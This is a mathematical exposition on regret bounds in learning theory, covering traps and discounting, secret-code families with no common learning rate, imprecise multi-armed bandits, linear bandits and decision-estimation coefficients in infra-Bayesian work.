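For a fixed γ, the regret tends to 0 as T grows, as continuity requires. For a fixed T, it tends to 1 as γ tends to 1, and learnability depends on this second limit. With β = 0.99, the environments L₁₀₀₀ and R₁₀₀₀ are less than 0.00005 apart, yet a patient agent that picks the wrong door loses almost everything. With even closer environments, an agent could still lose this much, but it would have to be more patient.

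### Why no fixed metric helps

The cause is the Lipschitz constant of U_γ. If two histories agree before step T and then have rewards of 1 and 0 respectively at every step, their utilities differ by γᵀ and their distance is βᵀ, so the Lipschitz constant is at least (γ/β)ᵀ. This lower bound never exceeds 1 if γ ≤ β. Once γ exceeds β, it grows without limit as T increases, so U_γ is not Lipschitz. Choosing β closer to 1 only raises the value of γ above which this happens.

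The Lipschitz constants of the U_γ have no common bound under any metric d on histories with the same open sets. To see this, take two histories that both have reward ½ before step T, where one has reward 1 from step T on and the other has reward 0. Let d_T be the distance between them. As T grows, both histories converge to the one with reward ½ at every step, so d_T tends to 0. The Lipschitz constant of U_γ is at least γᵀ/d_T, which for fixed T tends to 1/d_T as γ tends to 1, and we can make 1/d_T as large as we like by choosing T.

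We could change the topology by defining the distance between two histories as the largest difference in U_γ over all γ. Every U_γ is then 1-Lipschitz, but the space is no longer compact. For k = 0, 1, 2, …, the history with reward 0 before step 2ᵏ and reward 1 afterwards has utility γ to the power 2ᵏ. For any two of these histories, some γ gives the one with smaller k utility ½ and the other at most ¼, so they are at least ¼ apart and the sequence has no convergent subsequence.

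The remaining option is to let the metric change with γ and use γᵗ throughout. Each U_γ is then 1-Lipschitz and the space of histories stays compact, but covering it with balls of a fixed radius takes more balls as γ approaches 1. Histories within 0.1 of each other must agree for 230 steps if γ = 0.99 and for 2,302 steps if γ = 0.999. With two possible symbols per step, covering the space with balls of radius 0.1 therefore takes 2²³⁰ and 2²³⁰² balls respectively. Compactness guarantees that each number is finite, but proving a regret bound requires controlling how fast the numbers grow.

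### Learnable families without a common rate

Traps are not the only obstacle. A compact family can be learnable even though no policy learns all its members at a common rate.

Suppose an agent has two buttons, and each hypothesis specifies a secret code, a finite string of presses. The reward is 0 until the agent's latest presses spell the code, and 1 at every step from then on. The family also includes a hypothesis under which no code works and the reward is always 0. A hypothesis with a code of length k agrees with the no-code hypothesis for at least the first k steps, whatever the policy. The hypotheses therefore converge to the no-code hypothesis as the codes get longer, and the family is compact.

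The agent can learn the family by entering all codes in order of length. It finds any given code after a fixed number of steps, and the utility lost during those steps vanishes as γ tends to 1. The countable theorem then applies to every prior with positive weights.

But now fix γ and look for the worst code. Until the agent finds the code, every reward is 0, so a deterministic policy produces one fixed sequence of presses. There are 2ᵏ codes of length k, and each press completes at most one of them, so some code of length k takes at least 2ᵏ presses to appear. An agent that knew this code would get γᵏ. The regret is therefore at least

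γᵏ − γ^(2ᵏ).

For γ = 0.999 and k = 13, this is about 0.987. As γ tends to 1, we can choose k so that the regret for the worst code tends to 1, although the regret for each code tends to 0. A bound that holds for all hypotheses at once needs a structural assumption that excludes such families.

### Bandits with unknown guarantees

Bandit problems provide that structure, because the agent faces the same choice in every round. Its actions have no lasting consequences, and the rules for each arm stay fixed. Bandit theory usually uses total regret over N rounds instead of discounting. If total regret grows more slowly than N, regret per round tends to 0.

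In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set of distributions over outcomes. In each round the agent chooses an arm, and an adversary then chooses a distribution from that arm's set. Regret is the amount by which the agent's expected total reward over N rounds falls short of a benchmark, which is N times the highest expected reward per round that any single arm guarantees. In the example with arms A and B, the benchmark is 0.5N.

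The agent may never learn an arm's credal set. Arm A could pay 90% of the time for a million rounds and then drop to 40%. But the agent does not need to know the whole set, because it has no regret while A pays more than 50% of the time.

For ordinary arms with fixed reward distributions, a standard method is the upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB. If an arm has an average reward of r̄ after t pulls, UCB gives it the score r̄ + 2√(ln N / t) and pulls the arm with the highest score. If a high score is accurate, the arm is a good choice. If it is too optimistic, further pulls soon lower it. For K arms with rewards between −1 and 1, Kosoy quotes the bound

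8√(KN ln N) + 3K.

With ten arms and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 94,000, or 0.094 per round. No algorithm can guarantee regret below √(KN)/10 for every set of distributions, so worst-case regret must grow at least in proportion to √N.

For finitely many arms, known algorithms also handle credal sets. Adversarial bandit algorithms allow rewards to depend on the full history of earlier rounds, and they achieve regret of order √(KN) against the best single arm in hindsight. In expectation, that arm earns at least the highest reward guaranteed by any arm, so the same bound holds for regret against that guarantee.

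### Covering numbers and dimension

These bounds depend on the number of arms and say nothing if it is infinite. Compactness then helps, provided that the guarantees vary smoothly. Suppose the arms form the cube [0, 1]ᴰ, and the guarantees of two arms never differ by more than the distance between the arms. A grid with spacing ε has about ε⁻ᴰ arms, and one of them has a guarantee within ε of the best. An adversarial algorithm restricted to the grid has total regret of about

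√(ε⁻ᴰN) + εN,

ignoring constant factors. The two terms balance at ε = N^(−1/(D+2)), which gives regret of order N^((D+1)/(D+2)). For a million rounds this is about 10,000 if D = 1 and about 316,000 if D = 10.

The grid argument works because the Lipschitz constant is for the reward of a single round and does not change with N. In the problem of the doors, the corresponding constant is for the utility of an entire history and grows with the agent's patience. Even in a bandit problem, comparing hypotheses by their distributions over infinite histories would not help. Coins with biases 0.5 and 0.501 are nearly the same for a single toss, but several million tosses are enough to tell them apart. A policy could therefore do well with one coin and badly with the other.

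Linear structure gives much better rates. If the expected reward is a linear function of D features of the arm, regret of order D√N is achievable up to logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many arms. The precise bound in Kosoy's survey of earlier results is

D√(3072 N (ln N)³) + 2,

due to Dani, Hayes and Kakade, who also proved a lower bound of order D√N. The constants are large. With rewards between −1 and 1, total regret can never exceed 2N, and for D = 10 the bound falls below 2N only after about 640 million rounds. Its value lies in the rate.

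If the best arm beats every other extreme point of the set of arms by a gap g, total regret is at most 3072 D²(ln N)³/g + 2, which grows far more slowly than √N. The gap is positive if the convex hull of the arms is a polytope and the rewards are not all zero, but it is 0 if the hull has a smooth boundary, even though both kinds of set are compact.

Kosoy extends the linear theory to credal sets with an algorithm called IUCB, which also relies on optimism. The upper bound on its regret involves D_Z, the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and S and R, which depend on the geometry of the credal sets. Lower bounds for special cases show how regret must scale with each parameter, so dimension alone does not determine how hard it is to learn an unknown guarantee.

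### General decision problems

Appel and Kosoy treat a wider class of problems. Each model assigns a convex set of distributions over outcomes to each decision, and the adversary may use the whole past to choose from that set. They extend the decision-estimation coefficient from ordinary decision-making, which measures the trade-off between the regret of the next decision and the information it yields about which model is correct. A family of models has a small coefficient if every decision that might lead to high regret also tests the models well.

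The family of secret codes lacks this property. An agent that enters a wrong code of length 13 gets no reward and rules out only one of 8,192 possibilities. Unlike a distance between histories, the coefficient reflects this.

Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds do not match, but they are close enough to determine which families are learnable at a power-law rate, meaning that total regret grows no faster than N raised to some power below 1. Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to linear bandits with credal sets and to reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, and improve on the best earlier regret bounds in both cases. They do not address how much computation their methods need.

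These quantitative results cover only crisp hypotheses, as does *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's introduction to the subject. Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend it in place of their own 2020 sequence.

| Work | Hypotheses | Topology or measure of closeness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* | Countably many, with any bounded masses and offsets | KR distance between a-measures, Hausdorff distance between sets | Regret tends to 0, with no common rate |
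| Gelb | Countably many, crisp | The same distances, for sets of probability distributions | Regret tends to 0, with no common rate |
| Kosoy | Crisp, with linear structure | Norms on finite-dimensional spaces, which all give the same topology | Bounds in terms of D_Z, S and R |
| Appel and Kosoy | Crisp, with a suitable decision-estimation coefficient | Hellinger distance in the original theory, which gives the topology of total variation | Criterion for power-law rates |

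Hellinger distance suits these bounds because it reflects how many observations an agent needs to tell two distributions apart. A single exact observation distinguishes any two different point masses, so their Hellinger distance is the largest possible, however close the two points are.

The restriction to crisp hypotheses is less limiting than it might seem. Updating usually turns a crisp belief into one with varying masses and offsets, but a regret bound applies to a whole policy from the start and doesn't involve the updated beliefs. The bound has to account for masses and offsets only if a hypothesis has them before the first observation, as when an agent starts from a belief that it has already updated.
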